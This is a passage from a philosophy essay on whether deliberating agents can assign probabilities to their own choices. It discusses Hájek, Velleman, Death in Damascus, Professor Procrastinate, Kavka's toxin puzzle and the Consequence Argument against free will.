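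### Can a credence disappear and come back?

Alan Hájek is the most thorough critic of the crowding-out thesis. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek, 2016), he answers the main arguments for it and warns that "credence gaps", propositions to which nobody can rationally assign a probability, would cause problems throughout probability theory. The usual formula for the probability of a result given an act divides by the probability of the act. It is therefore undefined if Ted has no probability for getting up, just as it was undefined for staying when he was certain that he would not stay.

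*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several of Hájek's examples. In one, you think in the morning that there is a 50 per cent chance you will choose red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, this credence vanishes when you start deliberating at seven o'clock, and a credence appears again once you have chosen. But on the standard theory, people should change their credences only in response to evidence, and nothing you learned made the first one vanish. In another example, you are predicting an unidentified person's choices when you discover that the person is you. It would be odd if all your predictions disappeared at that moment. Hájek also thinks that you usually have better evidence about your choice than onlookers do, so it is strange that they may assign probabilities to it and you may not.

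Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are common, because any real reasoner who takes time to revise her opinions will have them. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, and nobody, including her, can yet say what the new figure will be.

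The example shows that a gap can be harmless, but not that deliberation must produce one. Miss Marple could keep her 75 per cent as a provisional figure until she has finished, as Liu and Price allow. Ted also differs from her because he has no new evidence about himself to work through. Rabinowicz agrees with Ramsey that a decider can have probabilities for results given her acts without having any for the acts, so those probabilities need not come from the formula that divides by the probability of the act. The strong thesis would then cause less damage than Hájek fears, but this does not show that the thesis is true.

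The gaps might matter more in game theory. Game theorists often assume that every player knows that all the players are rational. If a player also knows which moves are rational, she knows that she will not make any others, which contradicts the weak thesis. Rabinowicz suggests that for most purposes it is enough for each player to believe that the others are rational. He is less sure that a similar change will work for theories that give every player a probability for each combination of moves, including her own.

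In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that Hájek defeats most of the arguments for the thesis but overlooks why people find it attractive. Vavova finds his examples, such as choosing wine, too easy, and borrows a harder one from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. You are thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, and you have kept about 30 per cent of your past exercise resolutions. If you believe that you will keep this one, you are ignoring your evidence, but if you believe that you probably won't, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to do it. Yet people make difficult resolutions all the time, for example when they marry or give up smoking.

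In a second version, you are sure to keep up the training, but you can run only if you win a place in a lottery, which has a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker would offer the same odds in both cases. According to Vavova, you should not treat them alike, because keeping up the training is up to you, unlike winning the lottery. If you regard giving up as something that might just happen to you, you are mistaken about what you control, and you may even bring about the failure you predicted.

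Vavova still gives the statistics a role, since a smoker who knows how often people fail to give up can arrange for support and avoid trying at a stressful time. Deliberation therefore only "complicates" prediction, and Vavova tentatively suggests two ways it might do so. You might be more confident of success than the 30 per cent figure alone would justify, or you might treat that figure as a less reliable estimate in your own case than in the lottery.

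Vavova is right that the two cases call for different attitudes, but neither suggestion seems necessary to explain why. The 30 per cent figure already reflects that training was up to you on every earlier occasion and you still usually stopped. You can accept this figure and also believe that you will go on training if you decide to each morning. In the lottery, no decision of yours has that effect. The example is also about whether you will stick to a decision over several months, whereas supporters of the strong thesis usually apply it only to the choice you are making now.

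### Ignorance, or beliefs that make themselves true?

Whether or not people have act credences, their options seem open to them while they deliberate. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, compares two kinds of explanation for this. Both appeal to the decider's beliefs, and neither implies that her choice is undetermined.

The first kind of account appeals to ignorance. Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On accounts like Levi's and Kapitan's, both options seem open because her beliefs do not settle which she will choose. Fernandes prefers this kind of account but does not accept the strong thesis. On Fernandes's view, Tamsin may think it 90 per cent likely that she will go to bed, as long as she still regards staying up as a serious possibility.

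David Velleman gives the other kind of explanation. He thinks decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs about what one will do. Tamsin has some desire to read, some desire to sleep, and a standing desire to know what she is doing. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this last desire adds to her motivation to stay up, and she does. The same goes for going to bed, so she will be right whichever she believes. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. He thinks we mistake it for the power to bring about any of several undetermined futures.

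Joyce and Ismael also think that decisions are beliefs that make themselves true, but on their view the belief is about the decision, not the act. Velleman's Tamsin believes that she will stay up, and this belief helps cause her to do so. On Joyce and Ismael's view, she believes that she is deciding to stay up, and her deciding consists in having this belief. They compare it to saying "I promise", which makes a promise rather than reporting one. Joyce infers that a decider who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her present act on the evidence she already has about what she will do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. On his account, Tamsin's confidence that she will decide to stay up rises and falls with how attractive staying up seems to her. She normally stops deliberating when she is certain of one decision or the other, and at that point she has decided.

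The two kinds of explanation disagree about a decider who already knows what she will do. Suppose Tamsin's partner, who is always right about these things, tells her she will go to bed, and she believes it. If openness depends on ignorance, she can no longer deliberate about whether to stay up. She still can if openness depends on self-fulfilling beliefs, because if she came to believe she would stay up, she would. Velleman accepts that she would have this freedom even if her total evidence guaranteed that she would go to bed. On his view, Ted could read in the physicist's notes that he is about to get up, know that the notes are correct, and still be entitled to believe that he will stay.

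Fernandes has two main objections to this. One is that a belief can make itself true even when someone forms it in the ordinary way, on the basis of evidence. If Tamsin believes her partner's prediction, she may go to bed because she wants to do what she expects to do. On Velleman's account, she then has the same epistemic freedom over this belief as over a decision. But she has only believed what someone told her, so epistemic freedom can't explain why decisions in particular seem free.

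The other objection is more serious. Tamsin's belief that she will stay up would be justified once she had formed it, but this does not justify her in forming it. Fernandes adapts an example from Rae Langton in which a boy called Carlo wonders what he will get for Christmas. Every year, his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would be right, and the same is true of many other toys. Even if Carlo knows this, he has no evidence now that he will get a bear rather than a train, so he would not be justified in believing it. Before she decides, Tamsin likewise has no evidence that she will stay up rather than go to bed.

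Tamsin has reasons for staying up that Carlo lacks, such as wanting to know how the book ends. But these are reasons for acting, not evidence that she will act. If a state she forms for such reasons counts as a belief, it is a very unusual one.

Fernandes suspects that Velleman's account works only if Tamsin already seems able to form either belief at will. Raamy knows that he is stubborn enough to do whatever he believes he will do, so if he believed that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles, he would. He also knows that he is so afraid of crocodiles that he can't even imagine swimming there. Swimming does not seem open to him, although believing that he would swim would make it true. To exclude cases like this, Velleman would have to add that the decider seems able to form the belief. But if decisions are beliefs, this means that she seems able to make the decision, which is what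 he set out to explain.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree much less than they suppose. For Ramsey, a belief is a response to evidence, and an intention is not a belief. When Ted decides to get up, he forms an intention, which then gives him evidence that he will get up. For Joyce, the intention itself includes a belief that he will. Joyce therefore says that Ted predicts his act as he decides, while Levi says that deciding excludes prediction. But by "prediction" Levi means an opinion based on evidence, and Joyce agrees that Ted doesn't reach his decision by working out from the evidence what he is likely to do.

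The word "agent" causes similar trouble. Suppose Ted has a digital assistant that constantly updates the probabilities of his possible acts, using his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If Ted and the assistant together count as one agent, that agent has act credences while it deliberates. If only Ted counts, the assistant's probabilities are not his credences, just as his wife's are not. Liu and Price conclude that describing a system with act credences is trivial, and that the more interesting question is what all sides agree deliberation excludes.

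Liu and Price find the answer in what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. But to find out whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you have to consult your memory, just as you would need evidence about anyone else's beliefs. Richard Moran, whose work Liu and Price draw on, says that the same holds for action. Ted normally answers the question "What am I going to do now?" by considering whether the beer is worth the trip. He then knows what he will do because he has made up his mind.

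In one of their examples, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest every morning whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His predictions about tomorrow are always wrong. One day she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The second question is odd because, while he is still deciding, the only natural way for him to answer it is to answer the first. If he instead says, "I expect so, I usually do," he has not yet ordered toast.

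Liu and Price's view explains Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis, on which a decider need not base her beliefs about her act on her earlier evidence. They go slightly further and say that she can't do so while she is deliberating, because she has stopped treating her act as something to find out about.

That seems right about the moment of deciding, but deliberation often lasts longer than a moment. Ted can stop to ask himself how likely he is to get up, perhaps because his wife wants to know whether to make room in the fridge, and then go back to considering whether he should. Rabinowicz discusses a version of the thesis that allows for this, in which one part of the mind keeps the prediction while another part makes the choice without using it. On that version, Ted can keep his 90 per cent estimate while he deliberates, but he can't use it to settle his choice.

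### Death in Damascus

In some decisions, however, a prediction of one's own act seems to affect which act is best. In a well-known example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death is already waiting in the city where he predicted the man would be, and his predictions are very reliable. Surviving is worth 10 to the man and dying is worth 0.

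Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. If he takes Death's prediction to be perfectly reliable, p is also his credence that Death is waiting there. His chance of surviving in Aleppo is then 1 − p, and his chance of surviving in Damascus is p, so

- going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p)
- staying in Damascus is worth 10p

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
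|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

If the man is inclined to flee, he becomes confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks much better. But as he becomes inclined to stay, he becomes confident that Death is in Damascus, and fleeing looks better again. His deliberation can settle only at p = 1/2, where the two values are equal. This is a fixed point, like the announcement of 1/2 that was accurate for the contrary device.

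Whether he reaches it depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose he moves p towards the better act by 0.02 for each unit of difference in value. Starting from 0.9, he moves to 0.74, then 0.644, then about 0.586, and keeps getting closer to 1/2. If he moves p by 0.1 for each unit instead, he alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

Even when p is 1/2, he has not made a choice. He has no reason to prefer either city, and if he picks Aleppo, p rises to 1 and he wishes he had picked Damascus. Fischer (2001), reviewing Howard Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*, reports that Sobel calls this kind of problem the Samarra Problem and holds that no choice in it is rational, because the man could not endorse any choice on reflection.

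Spohn claims that act credences have no useful role. Rabinowicz answers with this example, in which they explain why the man keeps changing his mind. Spohn replied that decision theory is about which choice is rational, not about how people reach it. But p does more here than describe that process, because the man uses it to calculate what each city is worth. Joyce's formula is still correct, in that the only probabilities in it are for which city Death is in, but the man's opinion about where Death is depends on his opinion about where he himself will go. So act credences drop out of the calculation only if his opinions about the rest of the world do not depend on them.

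Levi can't accept this calculation. If the man assigns no probability to going to Aleppo, he assigns none to Death being there either. Levi would have him ask how likely he is to survive given that he goes to Aleppo, and how likely given that he stays. With a perfect predictor, both answers are zero whatever p is. He then has no reason to keep changing his mind, but he also has no reason to prefer either city.

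Liu and Price can explain part of this disagreement as another difference in terms. They allow that Ramsey could accept a decider who forms a partial intention, notices it, predicts her act from it, and then reconsiders. The man's p could be a prediction of this kind, made between stages of his deliberation. But even if Levi and Joyce agreed on what to call a belief, they would still calculate the value of fleeing differently. If p is 0.2, fleeing is worth 8 on the calculation that uses p and nothing on Levi's.

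Ted's decision does not have this complication, because nobody's prediction of what he will do affects whether there is beer in the fridge. Getting up is worth 10 to him and staying is worth 8, however confident he is that he will get up.

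## How should a planner treat her own later choices?

Ted decides about the beer and gets up within a minute, so he has little reason to wonder whether he will follow through. Someone who agrees in March to give a talk in June has more reason to wonder, because her plan depends on choices she hasn't made yet, such as spending a weekend in May on her slides instead of at the beach.

She can forecast how she will spend the weekend in May by asking how often she has prepared her talks in the past, just as Ted's wife might ask how often Ted gets up. Or she can settle the matter now, deciding in March to spend the weekend on her slides and making her other plans on the assumption that she will. Levi's doubts about act credences don't rule out the forecast, since supporters of his view usually apply it only to the choice a person is making at the moment. But the two approaches can lead her to opposite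 decisions in March.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) described a case of this kind in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known version in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He has the time and is the best person for the job, so the best result would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will probably keep putting it off, and the book may never get a review. Only his own habit of delay would stop him from writing it. If he declines, someone less suitable will review the book.

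Suppose that the three results have these values:

| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

If he treats the writing as a fact to forecast and gives it a probability of p, accepting is worth

10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

His record suggests that p is about 10 per cent, so accepting is worth 1 and he should decline. Declining is better whenever p is below 50 per cent. If he instead treats whether he writes as something he is deciding now, he compares 10 with 5 and accepts.

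Philosophers usually discuss the extreme case in which the professor could write the review but certainly would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out two rival views. Actualists say that what he ought to do now depends on what he would do later, so he ought to decline. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him over time.

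Critics of actualism complain that it lets people's vices excuse them from duties. It excuses the professor from helping with the book just because he tends to let people down. The complaint is harder to dismiss in a more extreme case. Suppose a murderer could easily kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody else. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

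The professor will follow possibilist advice only halfway. If he accepts because he ought to, he brings about the worst of the three results, and possibilists would give the same verdict however terrible that result was. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replied that the best advice to give may be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This reply works less well when the professor is his own adviser, because he can't get himself to decline by telling himself something he thinks is false. Possibilists can add that he has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write the review, but they then concede most of what the actualist wanted for the purpose of planning.

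Jackson and Pargetter accepted both verdicts. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they separate the question of how to evaluate an option from the question of which options to consider. If the professor is choosing between accepting and declining, he ought to decline. If he is choosing among whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, so the verdicts seem to contradict each other. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would never have had a duty to decline, so he can do everything he ought to do. The reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which set of options he should consider when he answers the invitation.

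Smith's narrower account of ability helps here. It says the professor is able today to write the review next month only if, were he to want to today, he would write it then. Later philosophers developed this into the idea that a course of action is "securable" if some intention the agent could form now would lead her to complete it. If a firm resolution today would get the review written, the professor can settle the matter today and should accept. If he would put off the work whatever he resolved today, he can only predict whether he will write it. The 10 per cent in the calculation should therefore be his chance of writing the review after making the firmest resolution he can, which may be higher than his record on careless promises suggests.

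The threshold of 50 per cent depends on the values in the table. *Probabilism*, a 2023 defence of using probabilities in such cases, has an example in which Stella can give Bob two injections. Together they will cure him, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that she will give the second if she gives the first. *Probabilism* (2023) assigns the following values to two versions of the case:

| | Both injections | No injections | Only the first | Expected value of giving the first |
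|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment, Bob stays ill | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −8,999 |
| Without treatment, Bob dies tomorrow | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −8,999 |

Stella should give no injections if Bob would otherwise merely stay ill, because 0 is better than −8,999. If he would otherwise die, she should give the first injection, because −8,999 is better than −9,999. To justify giving the first injection, the probability that she will follow through must be above 99.9 per cent if he would otherwise stay ill, but only above about 0.01 per cent if he would otherwise die. Weighing this probability against the stakes seems a better guide than either always assuming the best of oneself or always planning around one's faults.

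### Sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists met the same problem when studying saving and spending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) traced one source of such problems to the way people discount the future.

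The professor's delays can serve as an illustration. Suppose that the effort of writing the review costs him 3 on the day he does it, and that three days later he gets thanks worth 8. Suppose also that he divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. On any given day, he sees the following:

- Writing today costs 3 and brings thanks worth 8/4 = 2, so he doesn't want to write today.
- Writing tomorrow costs 3/2 = 1.5 and brings thanks worth 8/5 = 1.6, so he does want to write tomorrow.

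A procrastinator plans to start work the next day, but when that day comes, he puts it off again. He could go on like this forever while sincerely planning each day to start the next.

This can't happen if each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. If the professor multiplied values by 0.7 for each day of delay, writing today would be a burden of 3 for thanks worth about 2.74, and writing tomorrow would be a burden of 2.1 for thanks worth about 1.92. He wouldn't want to write on either day, and he would know from the start that he wouldn't write. Strotz showed that, without further assumptions, only this constant rate of discounting guarantees that people will later want to carry out the plans they make now.

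For anyone who discounts differently, Strotz recommended two strategies. She can bind herself in advance, or she can "find the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The latter is now called sophisticated choice, and the economist Peter Hammond did much to develop it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended an alternative called resolute choice, in which a person adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was her plan. The professor's decision tree shows how they differ:

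- He declines the invitation (5).
- He accepts the invitation, and when the book arrives
  - he writes the review (10), or
  - he puts it off (0).

| Planner | What he thinks when the invitation comes | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The best path is to accept and write, so I will accept. | He accepts and puts off the review. | 0 |
| Sophisticated | If I accept, I will put it off, so accepting leads to 0. | He declines. | 5 |
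| Resolute | The best path is to accept and write, so I will do both. | He accepts and writes the review. | 10 |

A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choice. He predicts what he will do there, removes the branches he won't take, and compares what is left. If he can bind himself, he may get more than 5. For example, he might give a colleague a large cheque to cash if the review is late. If the embarrassment of this arrangement counts as a loss of 2, accepting is worth 10 − 2 = 8, whereas a resolute planner gets the full 10 because he doesn't need the arrangement.

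But the professor can't get 10 just by calling himself resolute. The naive planner and the resolute planner think much the same thing when the invitation comes, and act differently only when the book arrives. If he has been naive about every previous review, he needs a reason to think he will be resolute about this one. McClennen's approach describes what kind of planner it would be good to be, which could be a reason to practise on smaller tasks, but it isn't evidence about what he will do this time.

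### Being paid to intend

The resolute professor is easy to sympathise with, because writing the review is still a good thing to do when the book arrives. He only has to resist a temptation. By contrast, Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described a plan whose last step brings no benefit.

A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you will still be free to change your mind about drinking.

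You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you can see this tonight, you expect not to drink. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning won't work, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention in the first place. The contract also excludes hypnosis, deliberate forgetting, and extra incentives such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

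Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Whether I get the money does not depend on whether I drink the toxin.
2. So tomorrow afternoon I will have no good reason to drink it and a substantial reason not to.
3. I know this tonight.
4. I can't intend to do something if I believe that I will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
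5. So I can't form the intention, and I can't win the money.

Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, because our reasons for acting limit our intentions just as evidence limits our beliefs. Normally this causes no trouble, since the reasons for intending to do something are the same as the reasons for doing it. But the billionaire's offer gives a reason to form the intention and no reason to carry it out.

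The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the second step. On his view, if you had good reason to form the intention, and nothing unexpected has happened since, you have good reason to act on it. He compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you with a million dollars and a day of pain. Not intending and not drinking leaves you with nothing. The former is clearly better, so he thinks that it is rational to drink when the time comes. McClennen's resolute planner would drink too. (Mele, in a 1996 paper on the puzzle, criticises both philosophers' answers.)

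Levy objects that the intention earned the money, and drinking the toxin adds nothing to it. Gauthier wants you to drink for the sake of your overall interests, but by the afternoon pouring the toxin away serves those interests better. Having promised yourself that you would drink doesn't help either, because you made the promise to get rich, you are now rich, and nobody suffers if you break it.

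This seems right about the afternoon. The trouble is that anyone who accepts the argument, and knows tonight that she will still accept it tomorrow, goes without the million. A sophisticated planner therefore loses money here through her own good reasoning, whereas the professor's forecast is about a lapse that he would regret. She has no bad habit to overcome. The puzzle shows that being unable to settle a later choice now need not be a sign of weakness, and that the ability to settle it can be worth a lot even when the later act is pointless. (Programs that have to rely on their own later reasoning face a formal version of this problem.)

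### Deciding against the odds

Vavova's example of a marathon runner with a poor record of keeping exercise resolutions comes from work by Berislav Marušić. In a later version, from *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler suppose that you have an 80 per cent chance of winning a starting place in a lottery. If you win one, and nothing outside your control goes wrong, you have an 80 per cent chance of running. Like Vavova, they think that you should not treat the two chances alike. You can make your decision to run conditional on winning a place, but not on whether you will run.

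A decision to run a marathon can have some conditions. If you sprain your ankle, you can stay at home without going back on the decision, because the injury is a reason not to run. Merely wanting to stay in bed on the morning of the race is not such a reason, so you have already decided to run in that case. Someone who says "I'll train and then see how I feel" hasn't yet decided to run the marathon.

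According to Marušić and Schwenkler, evidence that you may fail to run a marathon should affect how you prepare, but you should not use it to predict whether you will run. To prepare, you might join a training group, watch *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race to keep up your enthusiasm, and avoid basketball in case you hurt your ankle. They contrast your decision with an observer's conclusion that a politician will run for office. The observer is trying to match a fact that doesn't depend on his reasoning, but you can answer the question of whether you will run the marathon by deciding, because the answer depends on your reasoning.

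This sounds like wishful thinking. You want to run, you have evidence that people like you often don't, and you conclude that you will. Rae Langton, whose example of Carlo and the toy bear raised a similar problem for Velleman, called this sort of belief a leap of faith. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the usual demand for evidence doesn't apply to beliefs about acts that are up to you. Your reasons for running can affect whether you run, whereas someone who believes she will win the lottery because she wants to can't affect the draw by wanting it.

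They think the 20 per cent chance of failure keeps you from knowing that you will run. They compare you to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but then learns that people like her often make mistakes. She no longer knows the answer, even though her calculation was sound. But you may still have excellent reasons to decide to run. If people could only decide to do what they knew they would do, nobody could reasonably decide to do anything very difficult.

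Promises raise the same issue, and Marušić has written about them too. If the professor tells the editor that he will write the review while believing that he probably won't, he seems insincere. If he believes that he will, he seems to be ignoring his record. On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, he can sincerely say that he will write it, because he has decided to. The editor doesn't make that decision, so she has to rely on the evidence or on trust. That may be a reason for the professor to tell her about his record before she relies on him.

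Marušić and Schwenkler are right that deciding to run is different from predicting that you will. It is less clear that you can plan well without the prediction. In their example, you can train alone, join a group at a gym, or join the group and also hire a trainer. They suppose that joining the group gives an 80 per cent chance of success and that the trainer isn't worth the extra money. Suppose further that running the marathon is worth 100 to you and that the other figures are as follows:

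| Plan | Chance of running | Cost | Value using the forecast | Value if you take it as settled that you will run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train alone | 50% | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Join the group | 80% | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Join the group and hire a trainer | 85% | 30 | 55 | 70 |

If you take it as settled that you will run, you should save your money and train alone, which lowers your chance of running from 80 to 50 per cent. Marušić and Schwenkler don't recommend this, because they want you to take the difficulty seriously when you choose how to train. But to conclude that the group is worth its price but the trainer isn't, you need a rough idea of how much each would improve your chances.

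One objection to assigning probabilities to one's own later choices is that a runner who does so must think "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't," and that this is incoherent. It does sound odd, but so does "It will rain, though there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't," and forecasters can still be 80 per cent confident of rain. The runner can consistently say instead that she has decided to run, that she won't reconsider every time she feels tired, and that about one person in five in her position drops out. She uses the dropout rate to choose her training, and relies on her decision and her resolve not to reconsider it when she has to get up and train.

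### What determinism changes

People who write about Professor Procrastinate normally assume that there is a fact about what he would do if he agreed to write the review. The encyclopedia entry on actualism calls this assumption "counterfactual determinism". The assumption does not by itself imply that the past and the laws of nature fix everything. The same writers assume that the professor could write the review even though he would not. According to the entry, this seems to commit them to the view that freedom is compatible with determinism.

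*Probabilism* rejects all of this and holds that an act is free only if the future is open. Before Stella chooses whether to give the second injection, there is no fact about what she will choose, only an objective chance. If determinism is true, there are no such chances, since the state of the world in 1900 already entails what she will do. But Stella can do the same calculation with a 10 per cent figure that measures her own uncertainty, which she might base on how often she has followed through before. The best decision for someone with her information is the same whether or not the future is open.

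A planner should forecast her later choices but decide her present one because her present thinking has more control over the present choice. The reason can't be that the later choices are fixed and the present one is open. If determinism is true, the professor's answer to the invitation follows from the distant past just as strictly as his behaviour when the book arrives. He will normally give whichever answer he now judges best, so his answer meets Pereboom's efficacy condition. But he may judge now that he should write the review next month and still not write it. This difference in control is one of degree, and the cheque or a firmer resolution can reduce it.

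Determinism doesn't excuse him from trying, either. If he tells himself that setting aside a weekend for the review is pointless because it is already settled whether he will write it, he is repeating the Idle Argument. Even if the past determines that he will finish the review, setting aside the weekend may be part of what causes him to finish it.

Determinism does make one part of his reasoning harder to explain. Suppose he declines because he thinks he would not have written the review if he had accepted. The past and the laws of nature then ruled out his accepting, so nothing that happens will show whether he was right. Yet his decision was good only if that conditional was true, or at least probable. Jackson and Pargetter also rely on the claim that he could have accepted and written the review, which would have made the conditional false.

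## If the act was determined, what would have followed from a different one?

To compare options, people have to suppose acts they will not perform, as Professor Procrastinate does when he considers accepting the invitation and Ted does when he considers staying on the sofa. Each man relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something false were true.

If the past and the laws entail that Ted gets up, then a world in which he stays where he is must either have a different past at every earlier moment or contain an event that breaks one of our laws. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, this is true of any change to the present, however small. Ted was thinking only about a beer, not about a different past or a broken law.

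### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen used the same facts to argue that free will and determinism are incompatible. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, quotes his informal statement of the argument and a more formal version by Ismael. Slightly shortened, it goes as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do.
2. We have no control over the past.
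3. We have no control over the laws of nature.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, we have no control over what we do.

Unlike the Idle Argument, this one is compatible with Ted's thinking getting him off the sofa. Its conclusion is only that he couldn't have done anything else. The argument relies on the unstated principle that if we have no control over certain facts, we have no control over anything they entail. That sounds right in simple cases. If I can't control whether it rains or whether rain makes the road wet, I can't stop the road from getting wet when it rains.

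David Lewis, who had earlier answered Scriven's argument about unpredictability with Jane Richardson, replied to van Inwagen in a 1981 paper called *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* Lewis was willing to say that someone in Ted's position could have stayed, and that if he had, a law would have been broken. This seems to give Ted a miraculous power. Lewis's answer was to separate two claims:

- Ted is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken.
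- Ted is able to break a law.

Lewis accepted the first claim and rejected the second. To break a law, Ted would have to do something that was itself contrary to the laws, or that caused an event contrary to them. Staying on a sofa, unlike throwing a stone faster than light, would not meet this condition. If Ted had stayed, the event contrary to our laws would have been a tiny one slightly earlier, such as a neuron firing. His staying would not have caused that event, because the event came first.

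The third premise is therefore ambiguous. If it means that nobody can break a law, Lewis agrees, but it doesn't follow that Ted had to get up. If it means that nobody can do anything that would require a law to have been broken, the conclusion does follow, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept the premise.

Someone might object that Ted's decision to stay could itself be the first departure from the laws, in which case he would break a law by deciding. To avoid this, Lewis has to place the departure before the decision, perhaps in a neuron whose firing makes Ted think harder about the opening minutes of the game. This seems reasonable, but it makes the reply depend on how we imagine the other world coming about. The reply also shows only that van Inwagen's argument gives a determinist no good reason to deny that Ted could have stayed.

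### Small miracles

Lewis's existing theory of counterfactuals places the departure where he needs it. It holds that "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates this with Richard Nixon's washing machine. Suppose that Nixon doesn't press the button. The most similar worlds in which he does press it match ours exactly until shortly beforehand. Then, in a "small miracle", a neuron in his brain that did not fire in our world fires, and he presses the button. From then on, everything follows our laws, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

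The professor's reasoning makes sense on this account. In the most similar worlds in which he accepts the invitation, a small miracle makes him say yes, but he has the same habits as in the actual world because he acquired them years earlier. Those habits lead him to put off the review when the book arrives. So it can be true that he would not have written the review if he had accepted, even though the past and the laws ruled out his accepting.

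The theory also prevents a common mistake. Ted might think, "If I stayed, that would be because I wasn't very thirsty, so I wouldn't miss the beer." Philosophers call this backtracking because Ted reasons from a different act back to a different cause. This is a poor way to decide because Ted is thirsty and will still be thirsty if he stays. Lewis's theory holds his thirst fixed and changes only what he does.

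Other philosophers hold the laws fixed and let the past vary instead. On their view, if Ted had stayed, the world would have been different in 1900 and at every other time, though perhaps only in the positions of a few particles. Which view is right doesn't matter for Ted's purposes, because the beer would still be in the fridge either way and he doesn't care about the particles.

### List's other possibilities

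Christian List, whose work with Menzies defended the causal power of intentions, thinks we water down the idea of free will if we say only that a person could have acted otherwise had the world been slightly different. He argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that several acts really are possible for a person, even if physics allows only one future.

The argument depends on the fact that different brain states can realise the same state of mind, as different firing patterns realised the monkey's intention. Suppose that just before kick-off, Ted's whole state of mind, including his thirst and his interest in the game, could be realised in two ways:

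| Brain state | State of mind | What the laws lead to |
|---|---|---|
| B1 (actual) | M | Ted gets up |
| B2 | M | Ted stays |

Each brain state has only one possible future, so the physical level is deterministic. But if we describe Ted only in psychological terms, M can lead to either act, so the psychological level is indeterministic. List concludes that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it, and that the psychological level is the right one for asking what people can do. He adds that social scientists explain behaviour by treating people as choosing among several options, and that we should normally accept as real whatever our best explanations require.

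The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Once more* (2019), objects that a person about to choose is in only one physical state. If Ted's brain is in state B1, he will get up. Another brain could have been in B2 while its owner was in the same state of mind, but that does not give Ted a second option.

List replies to a similar objection, that indeterminism at the higher level only reflects our ignorance of the physical details. He says this merely repeats what he has already granted, that the physical level is deterministic. As he defines it, what is possible for an agent does not depend on the physical details. He also denies that options exist only in the agent's imagination, since decision theorists distinguish the options people have from the ones they notice.

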